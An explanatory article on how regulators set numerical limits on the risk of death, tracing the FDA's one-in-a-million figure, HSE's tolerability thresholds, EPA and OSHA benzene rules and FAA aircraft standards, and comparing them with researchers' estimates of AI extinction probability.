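# Regulatory Limits on the Risk of Death Compared with Estimated Probabilities of AI Extinction

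## What regulators mean by an acceptable risk of death

Governments set numerical limits on the risk of death that a chemical, a workplace or a power station may impose on a person. The best known is one in a million. In the United States, it usually means that a pollutant or a residue in food adds no more than one chance in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and regulators may restrict a chemical that exceeds it. Some AI researchers publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 or 10%, and even 5% is 50,000 times one in a million.

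How much that ratio means depends on what the regulatory figure measures, which varies by agency. The figure may be a risk per year or per lifetime, and it may apply to an average person or to the person most at risk. It is often the level below which a regulator stops asking for improvements, which is far lower than the level at which it refuses permission.

### Trifles in law and in risk

Regulators call a risk *de minimis* when it is too small to deserve their attention. The phrase comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, which the U.S. Supreme Court translated in *Wisconsin v. Wrigley* (1992) as "the law cares not for trifles". The Court treated the maxim as applying to every statute unless the statute indicates otherwise, and held that what counts as a trifle depends on the purpose of the rule. Miller (2024), in *De Minimis Non Curat Lex?*, traces the maxim to the late Middle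 Ages and says it is untrue, since a good portion of law deals with little things.

*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter from the National Academies Press that draws on a 1984 paper by C. Whipple, lists several practical reasons for extending this principle from lawsuits to carcinogens. Chemists had learned to detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, exposures that would have gone unnoticed ten years earlier. Carcinogens had also come to seem common, with natural ones in ordinary food. Agencies had a legal duty to regulate such substances but too few resources to deal with them all, so they needed a way to leave the smallest risks alone.

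If every substance had a safe dose, regulators could set the limit there and nobody would be harmed. But as a precaution they assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so they also had to choose a limit without a known safe dose. The chapter describes the de minimis level as a policy threshold that replaces the missing scientific one. These reasons for a threshold concern workload and gaps in scientific knowledge, and do not depend on any view about what one person may do to another. But the chapter also notes that the public could take a formal de minimis rule to legitimise risks that agencies had previously allowed only for pragmatic reasons.

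Risks that are negligible individually can add up to one that is not. In the *Wrigley* case, a chewing-gum company wanted to keep a tax exemption and argued that its other activities in Wisconsin were negligible; one of them brought in 0.00007% of its annual sales in the state. The Court did not decide whether any single activity was negligible, because together they plainly were not. Regulators face the same problem with risk. If drinking water contains hundreds of chemicals, each with a risk no higher than one in ten million a year, a person who drinks it may face a combined risk of several in a hundred thousand a year. Agencies mostly set limits for one substance or source at a time, and some allow for the combined risk by setting a stricter limit where there are many sources.

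### The level regulators ignore and the level they refuse

Regulators also set an upper limit, far above the de minimis level, on the risk they will normally permit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for both. The lower level is a risk of death of one in a million a year. HSE calls risks below it "broadly acceptable" and does not usually require further reductions unless reasonably practicable measures are available. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear the risk for the sake of wider society. HSE considers an activity above the upper limit unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. It calls all these figures guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly.

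The upper line is 1,000 times the lower one for workers and 100 times for the public, and most of the argument over real hazards is about risks between the two. HSE tolerates a risk in this range for the sake of the activity's benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

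American agencies arrived at something similar without setting it out in a single document. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens. The agencies had regulated every chemical that gave a chronically exposed member of the public a lifetime cancer risk above four in a thousand. Travis and colleagues called these risks *de manifestis*, after the legal idea of a danger obvious to anyone of ordinary intelligence. The agencies almost never acted on very small risks. For risks in between, the decision depended mostly on the cost of each life saved.

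"Acceptable" is therefore an ambiguous word. Sadowitz and Graham (1995), in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks Permitted by Health, Safety and Environmental Policy*, point out that a risk can be acceptable without being de minimis, and describe a dispute over this distinction. The American workplace regulator generally used a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000 as its benchmark for a risk significant enough to call for action. Labour groups complained that the regulator and some industry lawyers had begun to treat the same figure as a level below which they could ignore the danger.

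Crossing a de minimis level also has different consequences under different rules. The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, counts as a de minimis test any procedure in which the decision depends in some way on whether a probability is above or below a low threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million obliges the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider a stricter emissions standard, but the agency may decide against one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses certain carcinogenic food additives so that a heavy consumer's risk stays at or below one in a million. For those additives, the de minimis level serves as an upper limit, and the contrast with AI is greatest. Most other hazards have a separate, higher limit, so comparing a 5% chance of AI extinction with one in a million uses the lower of the two thresholds.

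### One person's risk and everyone's

All the figures so far describe individual risk, which Adler's *Against 'Individual Risk'* defines as the probability of death that a hazard adds for a particular person. Population risk is the number of deaths the hazard causes or is expected to cause. The expected number is the sum of the individual risks.

A small individual risk can go with almost any population risk. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the arithmetic for a risk of one in a million a year:

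1,000 people × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001 expected deaths a year

230,000,000 people × 10⁻⁶ = 230 expected deaths a year

The smaller group can expect one death in a thousand years. The larger group, the whole population of the United States at the time, can expect about 230 deaths a year. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat the two cases alike, though it is common sense to spend far more to save 230 lives than to save a thousandth of one. The chapter concludes that limits on individual risk suit cases where some people bear a high or unfair share of the danger, but can misdirect money where many people each bear a little.

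Neither individual risk nor population risk shows whether deaths come singly or all at once. Suppose that each of those 230 million people faces a risk of one in a million a year from scattered accidents. About 230 die every year. Now suppose that, instead of scattered accidents, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a single event that kills the entire population. Individual risk is unchanged, and so is population risk, at 230 expected deaths a year. But the second case has a higher societal risk, which is the probability of one event that kills many people together. (The National Academies chapter uses "societal" differently, to mean the total number of expected deaths.) HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once, because a limit on individual risk can fail to account for them.

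### Added risk, and the person who bears most of it

People already face other risks of death, so a regulator needs to know how much a hazard adds, which is called its incremental risk. In Adler's example, a man's chance of cancer is 0.01 without exposure to a toxin and 0.0101 with it, so the toxin's incremental risk is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. HSE puts the background risk of death at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime, so its de minimis level is about a ten-thousandth of that background risk.

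Another measure is the chance that the source itself kills Jim, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. The two measures usually agree for a pollutant, but they differ when the same activity both kills people and saves lives. In HSE's example, electricity carries an individual risk of death of around one in a million a year, but the light, heat and life-support machines it powers save many more people than electricity kills. Its net effect is therefore to reduce a person's chance of dying.

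Exposure also varies from person to person, so regulators have to decide whose risk to compare with the limit. A common choice, used in American rules on toxic air pollution, is the maximally exposed person, the real or hypothetical individual who bears the largest risk from the source. For food additives, the FDA uses the consumer at the 90th percentile, who eats more of the additive than nine people in ten. One of the American safety goals for nuclear power uses an average individual near the plant.

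HSE normally assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with fixed habits, such as a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near a chemical. Otherwise, an employer could keep each worker's exposure short by repeatedly replacing staff, then argue that nobody's risk was high enough to need controls.

Whom a risk limit applies to can matter as much as the number chosen. Sadowitz and Graham observe that the FDA adopted one in a million to protect some 200 million consumers of meat, whereas several EPA offices applied the same figure to a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure. If all 200 million consumers bore a lifetime risk of one in a million, the population risk would be 200 cases of cancer over their lifetimes. Around a factory, perhaps only a handful of people face a risk near the maximum. Travis and colleagues found that almost a third of the population risks in their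 survey were calculated by multiplying the maximum individual risk by the whole population, which assumes that everyone has the greatest exposure. They preferred the other method, which adds up people's differing exposures.

### Per year or per lifetime

The American one in a million for carcinogens covers a lifetime, which regulators conventionally take as 70 years; the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, a teaching slide, states it in that form. HSE's one in a million covers a single year. For risks this small, converting between them takes one multiplication or division:

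lifetime risk ≈ annual risk × 70

Two limits of "one in a million" can differ seventyfold if one applies to a single year and the other to a 70-year lifetime. A lifetime risk of 10⁻⁶ is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in 70 million, while an annual risk of 10⁻⁶ is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ over a lifetime, or one in 14,000.

| Line | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Common American de minimis level for carcinogens | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
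| HSE's de minimis level | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

A member of the public who spent a whole life at HSE's upper limit would have about a 7 in 1,000 chance of dying from that one source (bottom row). Many of the American figures give the chance of developing cancer, which is not always fatal, while the British figures from HSE give the chance of death.

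Multiplying an annual risk by 70 to get a lifetime risk overstates the result when the annual risk is large, because it ignores the chance that the person has already died in an earlier year. For a constant annual risk *a*, the exact risk of dying within 70 years is 1 − (1 − *a*)⁷⁰. At one in a million per year, the two methods give almost the same result. At 1% per year, multiplication gives 70% and the exact formula gives about 51%. Estimates of AI risk are often large enough for this difference to matter.

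### Why extinction is an unusual case

For almost every hazard that regulators deal with, individual risk differs from the probability of the accident. A chemical plant may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding this year, while a person across town has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the explosion. Human extinction would kill everyone, so each living person's risk of dying in it roughly equals the probability that it happens, and there is no maximally exposed person. The two are not exactly equal because an old person, for example, may well die of something else before a danger that lies decades ahead. Population risk is the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive. With about eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 5% chance to 400 million. The probability of extinction is also the societal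 risk, so it determines all three measures.

### Complaints and contractualism

A limit on individual risk concerns each person separately, as does contractualism, a theory in moral philosophy whose best-known advocate is T. M. Scanlon. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes the theory as holding that an act is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. A person's objection to a principle is called a complaint, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. Complaints do not add up across people, so no number of headaches outweighs one death. Ex ante contractualism, developed by Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*, extends this to uncertain harms by judging each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a complaint weakens as the harm becomes less likely. Frick imagines a million children whom a virus will kill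 unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg, while another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children will probably die if the second vaccine is used, but it is the right choice on the ex ante view because it offers every child the better prospect. The rival ex post view judges by the outcome and favours the first vaccine, because under the second some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than that of any child with a paralysed leg. For an ex ante contractualist, a one-in-a-million risk of death gives a person a complaint one-millionth as strong as the complaint against certain death, whether a thousand people bear that risk or 230 million.

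## Food: how one in a million was chosen for cancer-causing residues

The American one-in-a-million limit grew out of a law that tolerated no cancer risk. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Two years later Congress added a similar clause to the law on dyes for food, drugs and cosmetics. The FDA could judge whether a laboratory test was sound, but once a sound test showed that a substance caused cancer in rats, the agency had to refuse it, however little people would eat.

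The argument for so strict a rule was that nobody could say how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress this and added that people already met some carcinogens they could not avoid, which made it more important to keep out the avoidable ones. Judge Williams quoted his testimony at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a later case about the dye clause.

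Farmers were giving cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer, to make them grow faster. In 1962 Congress added an exception for livestock drugs, called the DES proviso. It let the FDA approve a cancer-causing drug for farm animals if test methods approved by the agency found "no residue" of the drug in the edible parts of the animal.

Congress did not specify how sensitive those methods had to be. As chemists' tests improved, they could detect traces of a drug in liver where earlier tests had found "no residue". With a sensitive enough test, hardly any drug would pass. The FDA therefore had to decide how small a residue a test must be able to detect, and for that it needed to know what dose was small enough to accept.

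### From a hundred animals to one in 100 million

In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute proposed calculating a dose so low that the added lifetime risk of cancer would be no more than 1 in 100 million, which Mantel called "virtually safe". No laboratory can observe a risk that small, because it would need hundreds of millions of animals, so researchers give high doses to a few animals and estimate the risk at lower doses from the results.

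Suppose that 100 animals receive a certain daily dose and none develops a tumour. The true tumour rate at that dose may still be above zero, because the researchers may have been lucky. Mantel and Bryan therefore started from the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. At 99% confidence, this is about 4.5%:

1 − 0.01^(1/100) ≈ 0.045

They then needed an assumption about how fast the risk falls as the dose falls. They used a bell curve, on which a risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below. They assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further down. *An Improved Mantel-Bryan Procedure for 'Safety' Testing of Carcinogens*, a later refinement of the method, describes this slope as conservative: if the real slope is steeper, the real risk at low doses is smaller than the calculated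 one. The required cut in the dose is then:

10^(5.612 − 1.695) ≈ 8,300

The virtually safe dose is about one 8,300th of the dose the animals received.

Users of the method must choose the target risk themselves. Mantel and Bryan chose 1 in 100 million for the purposes of discussion, because their article was about how to test for safety and they had to define "safety" somehow. Mantel's explanation was "We just pulled it out of a hat" when the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly looked into the figure's origin for *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991).

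### The FDA changes the number

The FDA proposed using both the method and the number in the Federal Register in July 1973. A company that wanted to sell a cancer-causing livestock drug would have to supply a test sensitive enough to detect the virtually safe level. If that test found nothing, the meat would count as free of residue. The agency changed parts of the calculation, for example by estimating the slope from the animal data, where Mantel and Bryan had assumed one. It also proposed basing exposure on the people who ate the most of a food, and adjusting for foods and drugs that consumers encounter only occasionally. For example, if a drug treated a disease that affected at most 10% of animals, the calculation could start from a risk of 1 in 10 million under continuous exposure, because the consumer's actual risk would be a tenth of that.

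The FDA did not claim to have derived the target from science. It wrote that no experiment could prove absolute safety, and described the Mantel–Bryan level as "arbitrary but conservative".

The final rule of February 1977 raised the permitted lifetime risk of cancer a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. The FDA argued that this risk was "of insignificant public health concern", and pointed out that the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year. That comparison understates the difference, because the motoring risk over a 70-year lifetime is about 1 in 57.

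The FDA explained its reasons more fully when it reopened the rule in March 1979. Many commenters had called 1 in 100 million needlessly cautious, and the agency now agreed that it was "unduly limiting" without much benefit to public health. It required that the new number not significantly increase the human cancer risk and, within that constraint, "be as high as possible" so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted that it had difficulty choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and said it had taken the more cautious figure to protect health generally.

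These reasons explain why the FDA wanted a number well above 1 in 100 million, but not why it chose 1 in a million. An agency applying the same two conditions could have chosen 1 in 100,000. In his memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), Joseph Rodricks, an FDA scientist at the time, credits the choice to the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, who proposed it after long discussions with Rodricks and others.

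Hutt's proposal, as Rodricks remembers it, also changed the method of extrapolation. Several publications had shown that the Mantel–Bryan calculation could underestimate the risk at low doses. According to Kenny Crump's *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (2018), scientists had by then realised that a mutation in a single cell might be enough to start a cancer. If so, a substance that causes such mutations probably had no safe dose, and the risk might rise in direct proportion to the dose. Hutt wanted to use this linear model, although the 1977 rule still named the Mantel–Bryan calculation.

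The choice of model can matter more than the choice of target. The table applies both to the example of 100 animals without a tumour.

| Model | Target lifetime risk | Permitted share of the tested dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Bryan | 1 in 100 million | 1/8,300 |
| Mantel–Bryan | 1 in a million | 1/1,100 |
| Linear | 1 in 100 million | 1/4,500,000 |
| Linear | 1 in a million | 1/45,000 |

Under the Mantel–Bryan model, a risk target a hundred times laxer allows only about seven times as much of the drug. The linear model with a target of 1 in a million allows less than a fifth of what the Mantel–Bryan model allows at 1 in 100 million. In this example, a regulator who adopted both of Hutt's changes would therefore let people eat less of the drug, even though the risk target is laxer.

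The FDA withdrew its approval of DES for cattle and sheep in 1979 and revoked the official test for residues on the same day. The decision relied partly on studies of hormone implants, which showed that low levels of DES would remain in edible tissue even when farmers followed the approved instructions.

### What the number measures

By the time Kelly began asking about the one-in-a-million limit, it had spread from livestock drugs to pesticides and hazardous waste sites. Kelly and colleagues searched the literature and called the White House, the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. One official thought the number was the chance of being hit by lightning. Another replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." No agency could document where the number came from.

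Kelly concluded that the one-in-a-million figure was completely arbitrary and had hardly been debated, noting that the FDA received only two comments on it. The FDA wrote that many people commented, but the comments it described were objections to the earlier figure of 1 in 100 million, so both accounts may be right. Calling the figure completely arbitrary goes too far, because in 1979 the FDA published its reasons for choosing a number of roughly this size. Kelly's survey is better evidence that other agencies had adopted the figure without knowing those reasons. A former FDA lawyer told Kelly that people had repeated the figure until it came to be treated as firm policy.

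The figure is an upper estimate of the cancer risk that one substance adds over a lifetime of exposure, not a death rate. Kelly put an American's lifetime chance of developing cancer from all causes at about 1 in 3, and an extra one in a million raises that chance by 0.0003%. No study of people could be large enough to detect this increase.

Several cautious choices push the estimate upwards. The FDA starts from the highest tumour rate consistent with the animal results and assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk. If a company tests several related substances, the agency uses the lowest of the resulting doses. In its final rule of December 1987, it noted the "multiple conservatisms" in its procedures. The true number of cancers among 200 million consumers at the limit could therefore be far below the calculated 200, or even zero. It could also exceed 200 if people are more sensitive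 than the test animals, because the FDA calculates the risk to the animals and assumes that the result holds for consumers.

### The attempt to make an exception for dyes

The DES proviso covered only livestock. For other additives and dyes, the Delaney Clause had no exception for residues, and by the 1980s it applied to far more substances than Congress could have expected. According to the cosmetics industry, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

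In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics, although it accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It claimed an inherent power to ignore them under the *de minimis* principle, and indicated that any lifetime risk below one in a million would qualify. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the agency.

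The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the risks were trivial. Williams, who wrote the opinion, repeated the industry's examples of a one-in-a-million lifetime risk: eating a peanut every 250 days that contains the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a natural poison produced by mould, or spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. Both dyes posed a much smaller risk. The strict reading of the law could make cosmetics more dangerous, since a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other harm.

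The court nonetheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Congress had given the agency discretion over every other hazard from dyes but had required an automatic ban on those that cause cancer, and a House committee had rejected proposals to soften it. Williams thought the ban made some sense as policy because the public was frightened of cancer, legislators saw little value in dyes beyond their appearance, and Congress could change the law if the ban proved foolish. Five years later, the Supreme Court held in *Wrigley* that the *de minimis* principle applies unless a statute indicates otherwise, as the appeals court believed this one did.

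Williams also rejected the argument that an exception would save the agency work. The FDA had needed all the usual animal tests plus an elaborate risk assessment to show that the dyes posed a trivial risk. Saving work may explain why agencies want de minimis levels in general, but it was a poor justification for this exception.

### The law since 1987

The ruling applied only to dyes, and the court left open how strictly to read the nearly identical clause for food additives. In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause but did not repeal the clause.

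Some carcinogens are still legal in food because they are impurities in an additive. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), an appeals court allowed a green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. The Delaney Clause therefore did not apply, and the FDA could use its general safety standard, which requires "reasonable certainty of no harm". *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, points out that this standard has never meant zero risk, so the FDA can accept a cancer risk of one in a million.

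The FDA finalized its rule on livestock drugs in December 1987, two months after losing the case about dyes. The rule defined "no residue" as a residue that posed no more than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so meat could contain a detectable amount of a drug and still meet the definition. The Justice Department later concluded that the law did not support this definition, and the FDA proposed to delete it in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002). The agency issued the final version that December.

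The current rule still uses the one-in-a-million figure, but more narrowly, to set how sensitive a residue test must be. Under *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987, as amended), the FDA calculates the concentration that would give test animals a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and treats it as causing "no significant increase" in the risk to people. The company must provide a test that can detect the drug at that concentration or lower, and the meat passes only if the approved test detects no residue. If the test is more sensitive than the rule requires, a detectable residue breaks the rule even when its risk is below one in a million.

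The number is so low because Congress had allowed these drugs only where no residue remained, and the FDA therefore needed a risk small enough to pass for none. Kelly's analogy is that if nobody could measure when a car was completely still, the FDA might call one mile an hour "virtually safe". It would be a mistake to infer that one mile an hour is the fastest safe speed on a motorway, and Kelly argues that officials made a similar mistake when they adopted one in a million as the highest risk that people near a waste site should have to accept. The FDA encouraged the confusion by calling the figure an "acceptable risk level" in its 1979 notice, but it chose the figure as an insignificant risk and had found it hard to decide against one a hundred times higher. In its stated reasons, the agency did not judge a risk of 1 in 100,000, or even 1 in 10,000, to be too high to ask anyone to accept.

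## Air, workplaces and products: limits from one in a thousand to one in a billion

A court ordered the EPA to decide how much risk from hazardous air pollutants was too much. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the agency to set emission standards with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". The EPA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was wholly safe, so a strict reading of the law implied zero emissions. The agency calculated that a zero limit would end steelmaking, oil refining, and coal-fired and nuclear power.

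In 1976 the EPA required factories to install the best available technology for controlling emissions of vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics. It expected this to cut emissions by 95%, but never said whether the remaining risk was safe. When the agency abandoned a plan for stricter limits in 1985, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and argued that the law required zero emissions.

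The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). Judge Robert Bork wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so Congress had not required zero emissions. But the EPA had based its standard on technological feasibility instead of health. When the judges asked the agency's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the lawyer replied that the EPA could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much.

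The court required the EPA to proceed in two steps. First, the agency must decide what level of emissions is safe by asking what risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live". It may consider only the risk to health, not cost or feasibility. Second, it sets the standard at or below the safe level to provide the ample margin of safety. Here it may consider cost in deciding how far below the safe level to go, but cost cannot justify a standard above that level. The court left the EPA to choose a number for acceptable risk.

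### The benzene standard

The EPA gave the number two years later in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), which dealt with five industrial sources of benzene, a cause of leukaemia. The agency had asked the public about four ways to define an acceptable risk: a limit of one cancer case a year across the population, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk to the most exposed person, a stricter limit of 1 in a million on that same risk, or a case-by-case weighing of all the health evidence.

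The EPA combined them in two steps. First, it generally presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the maximally exposed person, who is assumed to breathe the highest predicted concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. The agency said this was not "a rigid line". It may reject a smaller risk if many people would fall ill, or accept a larger one if the estimate is doubtful. Second, it tries to reduce the risk to about 1 in a million for as many people as possible, considering cost and feasibility.

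The EPA supported its figure of 1 in 10,000 partly by surveying the risks that people already live with. These ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million over a lifetime, and the agency noted that its figure fell within that range. But the range is so wide that almost any figure would. The EPA also said that 1 in 10,000 agreed with many of its earlier decisions, and this consistency explains the choice better.

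The table gives the results for the four sources that still emitted benzene.

| Source of benzene | Highest lifetime risk before the rule | Highest lifetime risk after the rule | Expected cancers per year after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Storage vessels | up to 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.04 |
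| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 |

The EPA accepted two estimates above its benchmark, for coke plants and equipment leaks, because it believed that both overstated the true emissions. For storage vessels, it considered a further control that would have cost about $1.3 million a year and prevented one cancer in a century:

$1.3 million ÷ 0.01 cancers = $130 million per cancer prevented

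The agency decided against it, which left about 100,000 people near the vessels with a risk above 1 in a million, although the risk to the most exposed of them was well under 1 in 10,000.

Equipment leaks left about a million people with a lifetime risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the EPA expected one cancer among them every 25 years. Another 200 million had a risk below 1 in a million, and the EPA expected one cancer among them every five years. Most of the expected cancers were among people whose individual risk already met the stricter goal.

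### One review per industry

In 1990 Congress changed the law so that large polluters must first meet a standard based on the best-performing plants in their industry. The EPA then reviews the remaining risk within eight years. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the agency still generally uses the benzene approach in that review, but does the review only once for each standard. The EPA reviews the available technology at least every eight years.

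The difference matters when scientists learn that a pollutant is more dangerous than they had thought. In December 2024 the EPA proposed a second risk review for plants that make polyether polyols and emit ethylene oxide, a carcinogen. It dropped that review from the final rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (March 2026). The agency still adopted limits on ethylene oxide, but under the technology review, in which it may consider cost from the start.

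The EPA has since argued that the Clean Air Act forbids it to update a completed risk review. A group of states opposes this reading in comments published by the California Attorney General. In May 2026, the Environmental Protection Network objected to a related proposal to reconsider the 2024 limits on ethylene oxide from sterilisation plants, saying the change would increase the cancer risk of 14 million people living nearby. The figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million have not changed, but if the EPA's reading prevails, the agency could not use them again for an industry it has already reviewed, even if it later learned more about the danger.

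Congress also narrowed the rules in 2025 by repealing a regulation that had kept large emitters of seven long-lasting pollutants under the stricter standards even after they cut their emissions. Those plants can now move into the category for smaller sources, which has no risk review.

### Workplaces

The law governing the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it to set the standard for toxic substances that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers serious harm even after a working life of exposure. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

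The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

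Lawyers and regulators often place these two numbers on a single scale. Sadowitz and Graham, for example, describe Stevens as silent about the risks between them. But one figure is for a single drink and the other for repeated exposure. Someone who takes five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 of them:

128,000 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴

This is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 8,000. When both are expressed in the same terms, Stevens's trivial risk is about an eighth of his significant one, rather than a millionth.

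Stevens wrote that the requirement "is not a mathematical straitjacket" and left OSHA to decide which risks are significant. Only three of the nine justices supported the part of the opinion that contains the illustrations. OSHA nevertheless came to use a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as its benchmark.

The benchmark might not have settled the benzene case. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years, that would be at most 15 deaths, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each worker. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, citing a study of about 600 people with heavier exposure that had found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected.

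The justices also disagreed about cost. Justice Lewis Powell thought OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress should have decided whether the cost of preventing deaths could ever justify disregarding "the statistical possibility of future deaths". A year later, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust and ruled that the agency need not weigh costs against benefits. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as technology and the industry's finances allow.

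The feasibility requirement can therefore leave workers facing a risk that OSHA itself considers significant. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* lists the lifetime risks that remained at several of OSHA's limits in the 1980s: 8 in 1,000 for arsenic, 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene, and 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, which manufacturers use in plastics and fibres. OSHA did not claim that these risks were insignificant. In 1987 it readopted its benzene limit of 1 part per million, this time after finding a significant risk at the old level, and 1 part per million remains the general limit.

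For the same chemical, a worker at the legal limit could face 50 to 160 times the risk that the EPA presumes acceptable for the most exposed neighbour. One justification, according to the National Academies, is that workers are presumed to accept more risk in return for their wages. The National Academies also report that regulators compared the risks from carcinogens with those from accidents at work. In 1984 the average risk of a work-related death over a working life was 2.9 in 1,000, and 7.6 to 18.6 in 1,000 in mining and similar occupations.

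### Medicines, household goods and aircraft

Some medicines contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacturing that can damage DNA. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and companies, sets limits for these impurities in a guideline called M7, last revised in 2023. For an impurity whose potency nobody has measured, the guideline generally allows 1.5 micrograms a day in a medicine that people take for life. This corresponds to an added cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000, ten times the FDA's figure for residues in meat. The guideline allows a higher daily dose for short treatments because it assumes that the risk depends on the total dose. It does not cover drugs for advanced cancer, because those patients have more to gain from treatment and less time to develop a new tumour.

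The Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) 1992 guidelines on chronic hazards in household goods set the acceptable exposure to a carcinogen at the level estimated to add 1 in a million to the user's lifetime risk of cancer. The guidelines are advisory and help manufacturers decide whether a product counts as a hazardous substance. If it does, it usually needs a warning label, although the law bans most hazardous products intended for children.

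The smallest limit applies to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks the makers of large passenger aircraft to show that each catastrophic system failure has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is one that would probably kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA kept this figure when it updated the regulation and its guidance in 2024.

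One in a billion looks a thousand times stricter than one in a million, but it is not anyone's lifetime risk of death. It covers one type of failure during one hour of flight. Regulators worked it out from the accident record. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. To ensure that new designs did no worse, regulators allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

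10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 types of failure = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each type

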